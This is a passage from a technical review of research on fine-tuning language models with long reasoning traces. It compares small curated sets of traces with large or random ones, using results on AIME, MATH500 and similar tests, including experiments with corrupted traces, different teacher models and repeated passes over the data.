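Putting the same 20 traces in the prompt without training the model was not enough. The base model scored 5.4% and the instruction-tuned version scored 9.6%.

Traces from a model without long reasoning didn't work either. The team told Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to think aloud, doubt itself and backtrack, and collected thousands of correct solutions to the 50 problems. They then had the same model add more self-checking to the solutions. In one version, it inserted mistakes from a failed attempt and corrected them. The five datasets held between 2,499 and 4,953 solutions each, and the models trained on them scored between 11.1% and 12.4%, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter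 model. The solutions averaged only 1,200 to 1,400 tokens, which may explain some of the shortfall.

### Four rounds of human-written traces

Du and colleagues then asked people to write the traces. The volunteers were college students, professors and engineers who had all competed in mathematics. They solved the same 50 problems, and the team revised the solutions three times.

In the first round, the volunteers recorded their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to imitate reasoning models. In the second, the solutions followed a fixed series of headings. Each solution restated the problem, tried a straightforward approach, marked the obstacle with "But wait..." and then tried another approach. The third round added a section that worked through special cases, a classroom technique the team calls "going back to the first grade". The fourth put the steps in the order someone might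 have discovered them.

| Training data | Average tokens | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, round 1 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human-written, round 2 | 2,840 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Human-written, round 3 | 3,088 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Human-written, round 4 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Round 4, edited by a language model | 2,591 | 7.8 | 18.0 |
| Round 4, edited by a language model that saw 20 QwQ traces | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
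| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |

Every set in the table has 50 demonstrations. No human-written set came close to QwQ's, and no revision improved on the first round.

The team offers two explanations. The first is that several people wrote the solutions, each in their own style, and 50 examples may be too few for a model to find what they have in common. The second is that people tend to write up a solution after they have found it. A model working on a geometry problem might find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person who already knows this tends to state it first and justify it afterwards, which hides how they found it.

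The results fit the first explanation better. The fourth round was meant to fix the order of the steps, but its model still did worse than the first round's. When a language model rewrote the solutions in a more consistent style, the score rose from 4.5% to 10.0%, even though the solutions were less than half as long.

A second study, which used shorter solutions and other models, points to the same conclusion. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small base models on MATH problems with either the original human solutions or solutions written by a larger Gemma model. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH500 with the model-written solutions and 17% with the human ones, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 23% and 19%. After training on the human solutions, neither model scored higher than it had without training when given four worked examples in the prompt.

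Chandra and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. The training loss gives some support for this, since it started lower on the model-written solutions, meaning that the student already assigned their wording a higher probability. Having a language model paraphrase the human solutions also raised scores, much as editing did for Du's team.

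The choice of training settings may also explain Du's result. The team tried several settings on QwQ's traces, then used the best ones for every dataset. On the same 50 QwQ traces, raising the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) tenfold cut the score from 19.3% to 6.5%, and lowering it tenfold cut it to 8.5%. Those two lower scores are not far above those of the human-written traces. Nobody knows what the human-written traces would have scored with settings chosen for them.

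In this experiment, skill and effort weren't enough to match QwQ's traces. Experts spent four rounds on 50 solutions and got a much worse result than QwQ's traces gave with hardly any selection. People might still be able to write useful traces. Du and colleagues say they remain optimistic about it, and have released all four rounds for others to try.

### Changing the examples

The team next varied the QwQ traces, keeping 50 in every set.

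| Change to the 50 traces | Pass@1 (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Wrong final answers | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Phrases like "but wait" removed | 18.7 | 33.2 |
| Hard problems (QwQ solved under 30% of attempts) | 19.4 | 35.9 |
| Medium problems (30% to 70%) | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Easy problems (over 70%) | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| 25 problems, two traces each | 20.9 | 33.6 |
| 10 problems, five traces each | 21.2 | 33.2 |
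| Average of 2,421 tokens | 19.7 | 27.0 |
| Average of 4,008 tokens | 21.8 | 34.0 |
| Average of 6,049 tokens | 23.3 | 34.8 |
| Average of 7,898 tokens | 22.3 | 37.1 |

Training on wrong answers, easier problems or fewer distinct problems left accuracy about the same. Only the length of the traces made a consistent difference. Its effect on pass@1 was small, but the majority-vote score was ten points higher with the longest traces than with the shortest.

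The result for phrases raises doubts about how LIMO scored its examples. Ye and colleagues based 45% of their quality score on checking words and tentative words. When Du's team removed the ten most common phrases of this kind, including "but wait" and "maybe I can consider", accuracy fell by 0.6 points, or one to two problems out of 256. Removing the phrases leaves the checking itself in place, so LIMO's word counts could still have helped to find traces that contain a lot of it, but the student doesn't seem to learn from the words themselves. Du's results do support the use of length, which made up another 30% of LIMO's score, and simply choosing the longest correct traces might have worked as well.

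The starting model mattered far more than any of these changes. With the same data and settings, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored below the 72-billion-parameter comparison model, and the 14-billion version scored only slightly above it.

### Broken sums and shuffled steps

Five months earlier, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a trace a student model learns from. They took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged set.

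The researchers damaged either the content of individual steps or the links between them. Replacing digits at random changed the content, and might turn "8 × 12 = 96" in the cookie problem into "3 × 70 = 15". To damage the links, they used a language model to divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems.

| Training traces | Average of four tests (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
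|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Undamaged | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| All checking phrases removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 30.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

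(The paper's own table gives 56.7 as the starting model's average, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, which is also the figure in the text.)

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The first claim holds up well. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training, even though every sentence was still there and about the right problem. The model trained on fully shuffled traces began more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

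The second half is overstated. Training on undamaged traces raised the average by about 12 points, while training on traces with wrong answers still raised it by about 9, so about a quarter of the benefit disappeared. On AIME 2024, wrong answers lowered the score by ten points relative to undamaged traces, but that is only three problems, too few to be strong evidence. Corrupting 20% of the digits even gave a lower AIME score than corrupting 50%.

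Together with Du's results, these findings make a stronger case against judging traces by counting words. Traces still worked with the phrases removed, but not when they kept many of the phrases and lost their logic. A model trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used checking phrases 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, yet its average score was slightly lower.

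Li and colleagues also trained the model on short, ordinary solutions from NuminaMath instead of the long traces. Its MATH500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4% with the short solutions, but rose to 89.2% with the long traces. Training on short solutions is therefore enough to explain the similar drop in LIMO's NuminaMath baseline.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten examples, using ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than long reasoning. The model's average over five mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 64.0%. It rose to 62.6% with ten solutions that had wrong answers and to 51.6% with ten that had garbled text, but fell to 8.3% with ten bare answers and no steps. Across five random sets of ten, MATH500 scores varied by only about half a point around 81%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned a format,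 since ten examples could hardly have taught it much mathematics.

Errors do matter more when the student has less to build on. Chandra and colleagues also used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their three small models could barely do it before training. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers raised their scores to between 16% and 21%, while training on correct solutions raised them to between 34% and 38%. The elicitation account would predict this. A flawed example may be enough to bring out an ability a model already has, but the content of the example matters more when the model has to learn the ability from it.

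Tests on familiar problems can hide this difference. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on traces swapped between unrelated grade-school problems still got 82% of familiar problems right without ever writing a valid trace. On problems that needed deeper reasoning than the training set, answer accuracy and trace validity diverged even for models trained on clean data. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested milder corruption and found no significant loss when 5% to 20% of the reasoning steps in the training data for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were corrupted.

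### Noise in the questions

In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025, revised April 2026), Huang and Guo added noise to the questions and left the traces unchanged. A model wrote a short persona description for each question. The persona was related to the question in one version of the dataset, unrelated in another, and from a randomly chosen field in a third. Huang and Guo did this to LIMO and to 1,000 mathematics examples drawn at random from a very lightly filtered OpenThoughts collection. They also added personas to the test questions to compare every pairing of training and test conditions.

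Huang and Guo got their best result with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 76.7% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025, by training on the random OpenThoughts examples with related personas and testing with unrelated ones. The best LIMO result was 63.3% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. They argue that irrelevant text stops a model from relying on shortcuts, and that heavy curation limits how good the model can become.

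Their other results are less clear-cut. Training on the random examples with unrelated personas and testing on plain questions gave an AIME 2024 score of 33.3%, compared with 63.7% when neither the examples nor the questions had personas. This kind of noise was therefore harmless only when the test questions contained it too, which suggests that the model had adapted to a particular kind of prompt. Luck must also have contributed to the headline score, because it is the best of 16 pairings on that dataset, chosen by looking at the test results, and the paper describes the 32-billion-parameter scores as single runs.

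With no personas anywhere, training on the random OpenThoughts examples gave higher scores than training on LIMO, by 2.7 points on AIME 2024, 10 points on AIME 2025 and 13 points on GPQA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two sets came from different pools and had different teachers (QwQ-32B wrote all the OpenThoughts traces). But for large students, a thousand barely filtered traces from a good teacher worked at least as well as LIMO's chosen ones. Among students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, LIMO often matched or beat the random set, so selection may matter more when long reasoning is hard for the student to learn.

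### Eliciting or teaching

If these traces only bring out what a model can already do, the starting model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Li and colleagues tested this on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, by sampling many answers from each model before fine-tuning and counting a problem as solved if any answer was right. A model fine-tuned on 17,000 R1 traces solved about as many problems in one attempt as the same model had solved in 2 to 16 attempts before fine-tuning. The starting model could therefore already do most of what the fine-tuned model could, but not reliably.

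Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning helped it only marginally. Li and colleagues tried eight student models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Seven improved noticeably on several tests, though not all by as much as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Updating fewer than 5% of that model's parameters worked about as well as updating all of them, which is easier to explain if training adjusts an existing ability than if it builds a new one.

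*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes directions in a base model's internal activity that trigger backtracking when researchers add them to the fine-tuned reasoning model, but not when they add them to the base model itself. The directions existed before fine-tuning, but the base model wasn't using them for backtracking.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tests a similar idea by building a hybrid. The base model writes the text, and a classifier taken from the reasoning model determines at each point whether to push the base model towards a behaviour such as checking or backtracking. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, then training mainly taught the model when to use each behaviour, as the paper's title claims. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*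 also concludes that fine-tuning repurposes existing abilities. However, strengthening the relevant features in base models improved their performance by only 3.46%, so identifying these features is far from enough to reproduce the trained model.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) compares base and fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and finds that training reorganizes how a model's internal states change over a whole trace. Fine-tuning therefore seems to do more than activate abilities the model already has. The result is still compatible with the other findings, since a model can use its existing parts in a new arrangement.

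Stronger evidence that fine-tuning does more than elicit existing abilities comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. Yu and colleagues' review cites studies in which fine-tuning enlarged the set of problems a model could solve at all, which elicitation alone shouldn't do. The review also cites work in which models combined simple skills from their training traces to solve new kinds of problems.

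Both accounts are probably right, but for different amounts of training. Twenty traces contain almost no mathematics that is new to a 32-billion-parameter model, so they must mostly change how the model works through a problem. Hundreds of thousands of traces could also teach it new mathematics. Elicitation is the better description for the small sets in dispute here.

### How much of this is about Qwen

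Nearly all the experiments so far used Qwen2.5, and there is good evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of a problem and asked them to continue it in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. A model that hasn't seen the problem should almost never reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
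|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the share of problems that a model completed exactly. The two Qwen models completed many of the older problems but none of those published after the models' release. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds the same pattern in the newer Qwen3 base models.

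Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Wu and colleagues then reproduced a strange result from reinforcement learning, in which rewarding answers at random improved Qwen's mathematics scores. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen, random rewards brought no reliable improvement and only correct rewards helped. Putting the official chat format around the questions also sharply lowered the base models' scores, so some of the apparent gain from training was the model recovering from an unfamiliar format.

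This casts doubt on the most dramatic results. Yang and colleagues got their 27-point gain on MATH500 from ten examples using the model that had memorized the most. Some of that gain may come from better recall, and some from the model learning to present its answers properly. The AIME 2024 scores for s1 and LIMO, which have 32 billion parameters, may also be inflated, although Wu and colleagues tested models with only about 7 billion.

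Memorization doesn't explain the contrast between QwQ's traces and the human-written ones, because Du's team used the same base model and the same test for both. Many of their test problems also came from 2025, after Qwen2.5's release. It's harder to say whether so few traces would be enough for a model from another family, because twenty traces of long reasoning have so far worked on one model. Chandra and colleagues found that model-written solutions had an advantage in Gemma and Llama too, but they used ordinary solutions and hundreds or thousands of examples.

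### What fifty traces leave open

Defenders of selection can reasonably reply that Du's sets were tiny and the scores low. The best model trained on 50 traces got 23.3%. Perhaps any 50 traces can start a model reasoning at length, and the choice of examples matters only later, when there is something to refine. Du's finding at 50 doesn't contradict the gap that the s1 team found between chosen and random sets of 1,000.

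Du's examples also covered a narrow range. The "easy" problems were ones that QwQ usually solved, but they came from a pool that ran from roughly AIME level up to the national olympiad. LIMO's 16-point gap came from comparing AIME problems with the easiest levels of MATH, a much wider spread. Du's QwQ traces all came from that one capable model, so there may have been few bad ones for a careful selector to remove.

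The other reply is that people have to choose the teacher. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the same starting model on 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and 17,000 from R1. The copy trained on QwQ's traces scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, the same as QwQ itself, and the copy trained on R1's scored 56.7%. The choice of teacher made a bigger difference than any selection effect in the s1 or LIMO papers.

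It also isn't always obvious which teacher to pick, and leaderboards don't show a developer which one will suit the student. Yang and colleagues found that a teacher's stylistic fit with the student mattered more than its strength. Yu and colleagues report a similar finding from *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), in which teachers that reasoned steadily towards an answer could be better than ones that kept branching off, even when the latter were stronger models.

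Curation matters a great deal if it includes choosing the teacher. But choosing a teacher differs greatly from picking a thousand examples. A developer makes one choice for the whole dataset, and can do so by training a student on a small sample from each candidate teacher and comparing the scores.

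## The case that quantity wins

A few dozen traces from a good teacher can get a model to reason at length, but the resulting models are weak. Researchers who favour quantity argue that a thousand examples are enough for a large first gain, that later gains take many times more examples, and that the effort of choosing the thousand would be better put into generating extra ones. LIMO's results offer some support for this view, since the largest set the team tried produced the best AIME 2024 score.

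### Which problems a thousand examples solve

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual AIME 2024 problems instead of the overall score, and sorts the 30 problems into four tiers by how well existing models did on them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for s1 and LIMO, already solved the four Easy problems more than half the time. Models fine-tuned on small sets, such as s1.1 and LIMO, solved the ten Medium problems more than half the time. Another 12 problems were Hard, and almost no model could solve the four Extremely Hard ones.

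The team then fine-tuned the starting model on sets of different sizes, all made up of R1's traces for NuminaMath problems. They kept only traces with correct answers, spread evenly over subjects such as algebra and geometry. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Training examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely Hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
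| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 78.1 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |

Between 500 and 1,000 examples were enough to bring the model to about 90% on the Medium problems. The subject of the examples hardly mattered, since training on a thousand algebra traces or a thousand logic puzzles gave about the same score. On the Hard problems, the model was still improving well past a thousand examples.

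Sun and colleagues explain the difference by the number of steps that have to go right. One Hard problem draws a triangle inside a circle and asks for the length of a certain line. The team split it into four smaller questions. LIMO answered the first three at least seven times out of eight, but the fourth only twice. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is the product

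$$1.0 \times 0.875 \times 0.875 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$$

and LIMO in fact solved the whole problem in one attempt out of eight. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, got the fourth step right seven times out of eight and the whole problem six times.

Models trained on the small sets could solve hard problems but were unlikely to do so on a given try. With 32 attempts at each problem, models trained on a thousand examples solved between 80% and 90% of AIME 2024 at least once. R1 solved 90% with eight attempts. This fits the elicitation account, with the extra examples mostly improving reliability.

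The team describes progress on the Hard tier as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data raises the score by a similar amount, up to a ceiling of about 65%. Their scores flatten much sooner, rising only from 47.9% with 5,000 examples to 49.0% with 20,000. In the same tests, the OpenThoughts model trained on 114,000 examples scored 47.9%, and DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000, scored 50.0%. Only OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a million examples from a wider range of sources, reached 64.6%. A single model is weak evidence for a trend, and its higher score could be due to the wider range of sources.

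More data did not improve results on the Extremely Hard problems. R1 itself solved them in only 9.4% of attempts, so its traces gave a student model little to learn from. On a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, R1 kept returning to a standard counting formula when working through a few cases would have been simpler. A student trained on R1's traces is likely to do the same. The best score on this tier, 25%, came from a model that could run Python code.

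### A chosen thousand against an ordinary thousand

Sun's team also tested curation. For each Hard problem, they used a text-similarity model to find the 90 most similar questions in the pool, which gave about a thousand examples in all. Training on these produced a Hard score of 33.6%, compared with 28.4% for a thousand uncurated examples and 38.5% for twice as many uncurated examples. The curated set also had an unfair advantage, because the team chose its examples for their similarity to the test problems.

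In a second comparison, the team built one set from the questions most similar to the Medium and Hard problems and another from the least similar. The overall score was 56.0% with the similar set, barely above the 55.7% with the uncurated one. With the dissimilar set, it was 49.6%, about six points below the uncurated result.

This is a narrow test of curation. Neither s1 nor LIMO reports selecting questions for their resemblance to the exam, and selecting for difficulty or good traces might work better. Sun and colleagues also label their uncurated examples as long traces, so those examples may already have had the one feature that consistently made a difference in Du's experiments.

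On the same tests, the published s1.1 model scored 56.3% and the first LIMO model 53.8%, while a model trained on a thousand uncurated long R1 traces from a public collection scored 55.7%. The uncurated set did about as well as the two best-known curated sets, though this isn't a proper random control because the examples came from different pools.

### A thousand experiments on one recipe

The OpenThoughts project, whose 114,000-example set LIMO used as a baseline, later tested almost every decision involved in building a dataset. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reports more than a thousand experiments, all using 31,600 examples and the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

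The team worked in stages. They first compared several ways of finding questions, then carried the one with the best average score on eight tests of mathematics, code and science into the next stage. They held back four other tests until the end to check that they had not merely fitted the recipe to the first eight. R1 was the teacher until the last stage, when they compared different teachers.

| Decision | Better option (average score) | Alternative (average score) |
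|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best of 27 sources (38.8) | Worst of 27 (21.6) |
| Number of code sources | Top 2 (41.3) | Top 16 (36.4) |
| Answers per science question | 16 (36.2) | 1 (35.0) |
| Which mathematics answers to keep | A random half (41.6) | Answers that a GPT model verified (40.0) |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B (44.2) | R1 (41.6) |

(The standard errors are about half a point, so the third row is close to a tie.)

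The source of the questions made the biggest difference, but it didn't matter whether people had written them. On the mathematics tests, models trained on questions that a language model had generated scored 58.8%, and those trained on the human-written questions in NuminaMath scored 58.5%. Adding more sources lowered the average, because each new source ranked below the ones already in the mix.

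The project is best known for scale, but it found that choosing questions within a source helped. For code, the best method was to have GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and keep the hardest. For mathematics and science, it was to have GPT-4.1-mini answer each question and keep those with the longest answers. Compared with random draws from the same sources, the best filters added about four points for mathematics and six for code.

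The finding about several answers per question matters most for growing a dataset. The total stayed at 31,600 examples, so using sixteen answers per question left roughly a sixteenth as many questions, yet scores barely changed. A developer who has run out of good questions can therefore use the teacher model to generate more answers to existing ones.

To test answer checks, the team generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. No filter improved results enough to justify discarding data, so the final recipe has no answer check. This finding is more plausible given the experiments by Du's and Li's teams, in which traces with wrong answers worked nearly as well as those with correct ones.

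The choice of QwQ-32B over R1 was also unexpected. R1 scored higher on several of the tests, by 23 points on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, yet students learned more from QwQ-32B. (Li's team had found R1 the better teacher, but they compared it with QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier and weaker model.)

According to Guha and colleagues, the largest gains came from the choice of sources, question filters and teacher. In each case, people listed the options and chose between them by test score. Relying on judgement alone would probably have worked less well. The s1 team made diversity one of its three criteria, many projects routinely discard wrong answers, and most developers would pick the strongest teacher available, but the OpenThoughts experiments showed no benefit from drawing on many sources, checking answers or choosing a teacher by its own scores. However, the results come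 from one 7-billion-parameter student, and each stage built on the winning choices from earlier stages, so a different student or order might have led to a different recipe.

### From 316 examples to 1.2 million

To test whether the recipe would keep improving results with more data, the team trained models on sets of 316 to 31,600 examples, repeating the runs with the best choices from each stage. Scores rose strongly with size, and each big improvement to the recipe raised scores at every size. The team also reports that its data beat existing datasets, including s1.1 and LIMO, across the range of sizes when all were used to train the same 7-billion-parameter model.

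Guha and colleagues then built OpenThoughts3, which has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. These 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions, chosen from millions of candidates, because each question appears with sixteen answers from QwQ-32B.

| Test | Starting model | OpenThinker3-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
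| AIME 2025 (held back) | 8.0 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 53.7 | 33.2 |

On AIME 2024, this model scored higher than the second LIMO model, which has more than four times as many parameters, although different teams ran the tests. The gains also held on AIME 2025, which the team had not used to make any choices.

Size doesn't explain all of this. The team trained the same starting model on AM, a public collection of 1.4 million reasoning examples, and it averaged 42.1% over twelve tests. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3% with 200,000 fewer examples, and led by 40.7 points on AIME 2024. A poor recipe can still waste most of the data even past a million examples, which is evidence against the view that quantity makes curation unnecessary.

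### Sets in the millions

Developers of open models have mostly followed the large-scale approach. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolci Think, the fine-tuning set for the Allen Institute for AI's reasoning models. About a third of it, 753,000 examples, is mathematics from OpenThoughts3, with all sixteen answers per question kept. Nvidia also trained on several answers per question. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports an average of 7.8 answers to each of 353,000 mathematics questions in a first stage and 11.5 to each of 163,000 in a second. The later version, described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), was trained on millions of answers by DeepSeek and OpenAI models. AMD started from Dolci Think and added more mathematics, code and science for the model described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026).

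| Model | Date | Fine-tuning examples | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | December 2025 | 2.27 million | 2 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | December 2025 | 2.77 million, then 1.88 million (mathematics only) | Not listed |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | 5.2 million in mathematics, plus other subjects | About 1.5 |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 2.9 million | 2 |

These figures show what developers do, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. The sets also have to teach a model to chat, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so much of the data is unrelated to hard mathematics. All four projects then used reinforcement learning, which also affected their final scores.

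The developers were also selective about what they added. The Olmo team began with a mix of 100,000 examples and measured the effect of adding up to 100,000 more from each candidate source. One source of checked answers raised the average from 39.2% to 47.3%. Swapping the code portion for a different code dataset lowered the average to 34.5%. Instella-MoE's last round of fine-tuning used 512,000 examples that a program chose to match the model's mistakes. The model averaged 74.4% over eleven tests, compared with 72.9% when the same number of examples was drawn uniformly at random. The gain of 1.5 points is modest, but the model had already been trained on 2.9 million examples.

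Imitating other models also has limits. After fine-tuning its model on Dolci Think, the Olmo team fine-tuned it further on traces from Qwen3-32B, a strong reasoning model, and performance fell. *Olmo 3* attributes this to the model having nearly exhausted what it could learn by imitation. Preference training and reinforcement learning still helped. The 32-billion-parameter version's score on AIME 2024 rose from 73.5% after fine-tuning to 76.8% after both, and to 80.6% after a longer run of reinforcement learning.

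### More passes over fewer examples

Most comparisons of large and small sets are flawed because the model trained on the larger set also gets more parameter updates. Sun's team made five passes over every set, in batches of 32 examples, so a set of 100 gave the model about 16 updates and a set of 20,000 gave it more than 3,000. The model trained on 100 examples scored lower than the untrained one, but the cause may be too few updates rather than too few examples.

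In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of updates at 51,200, each on a single example. They varied the number of different examples from 51,200, each seen once, to 400, each seen 128 times. All the examples came from Dolci Think. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for three base models.

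| Examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 25,600 | 2 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 800 | 64 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For all three models, one pass over the largest set gave the worst result. Repeating examples stopped helping around when the model had memorized its training traces and could predict nearly every token. The team chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over 51,200 examples, which, if anything, favoured the large set.

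Much of the gap comes from answers the models never finished. After one pass, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. On GPQA, it finished 244 of 792 attempts after one pass and got 43% of those right. After 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 781 and got 41% of those right. The finished answers were about equally accurate, though the model trained for one pass may have finished mainly on easier questions. Repetition largely taught the model to stop and give an answer, which is a matter of form that a model could plausibly learn from a few hundred examples seen many times.

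Yu and colleagues' survey also concludes that fine-tuning for reasoning depends less on quantity than people had assumed, and that extra data can do harm. But the repetition result holds for a fixed and fairly small amount of training. The Olmo team trained the same base model for two passes on all of Dolci Think, which has about 44 times as many examples as Kopiczko's largest set. The resulting model scored 69.6% on AIME 2024, while the best score on that test in Kopiczko's runs of up to 16 passes was 44.4%. The tests and training settings differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points. A developer who can run millions of updates still has good reason to want more examples.

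The value of extra examples also depends on which model wrote them. In a separate experiment, Kopiczko's team kept the number of passes at 16 and raised the number of mathematics examples from 400 to 1,600. The average score rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher model, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

None of this supports careful selection. Kopiczko and colleagues dropped incomplete traces, later turns of conversations and anything over 10,000 tokens, but otherwise drew every set at random, including the 3,200 examples that beat 51,200 from the same data. Picking correct solutions didn't help either. With 400 examples and 16 passes, training on traces with wrong answers gave 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for traces with right answers. The LIMO team made 15 passes over its 800 examples, so repetition may account for some of what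 the team credits to their quality. However, the random sets came from a pool that the Olmo team had already filtered and tested source by source, and Kopiczko's team did not try a chosen set of the same size from that pool.

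## Does a chosen set beat a random draw of the same size?

Resolving the first dispute requires comparing a chosen set with a random control from the same pool, which neither Kopiczko's team nor the LIMO team did. If nothing else differs, the gap between the two scores is the effect of selection.

To isolate the effect of selection, the chosen and random sets have to come from the same pool and have traces by the same teacher, because a better pool or teacher can easily outweigh that effect. The sets also need the same number of examples, and the two copies of the model trained on them should get the same number of updates and passes over the data.

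Trace length complicates the comparison because many selection rules favour long traces, so a chosen set often has more text to learn from. If the training software fills each batch up to a fixed number of tokens, the longer set also produces more updates. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that use tools while they reason, therefore adds a second random draw that roughly matches the chosen set in its sources, tools, number of tool calls and total length. If the chosen set beats an ordinary random draw but not the matched one, its advantage came from those features. If it also beats the matched draw, the remaining gain must come from something else about the examples.

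### What 30 problems can show

The best-known random control is the one in *s1*, where the chosen thousand scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and a random thousand scored 36.7%. That is 15 problems against 11. Suppose that the 30 problems are a sample of all those the examiners could have set. The standard error of a score p on n problems is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

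or about 9 points. For the gap between two independent scores, the two errors combine to about 12.7 points, so the 13.3-point gap is barely larger than its own standard error.

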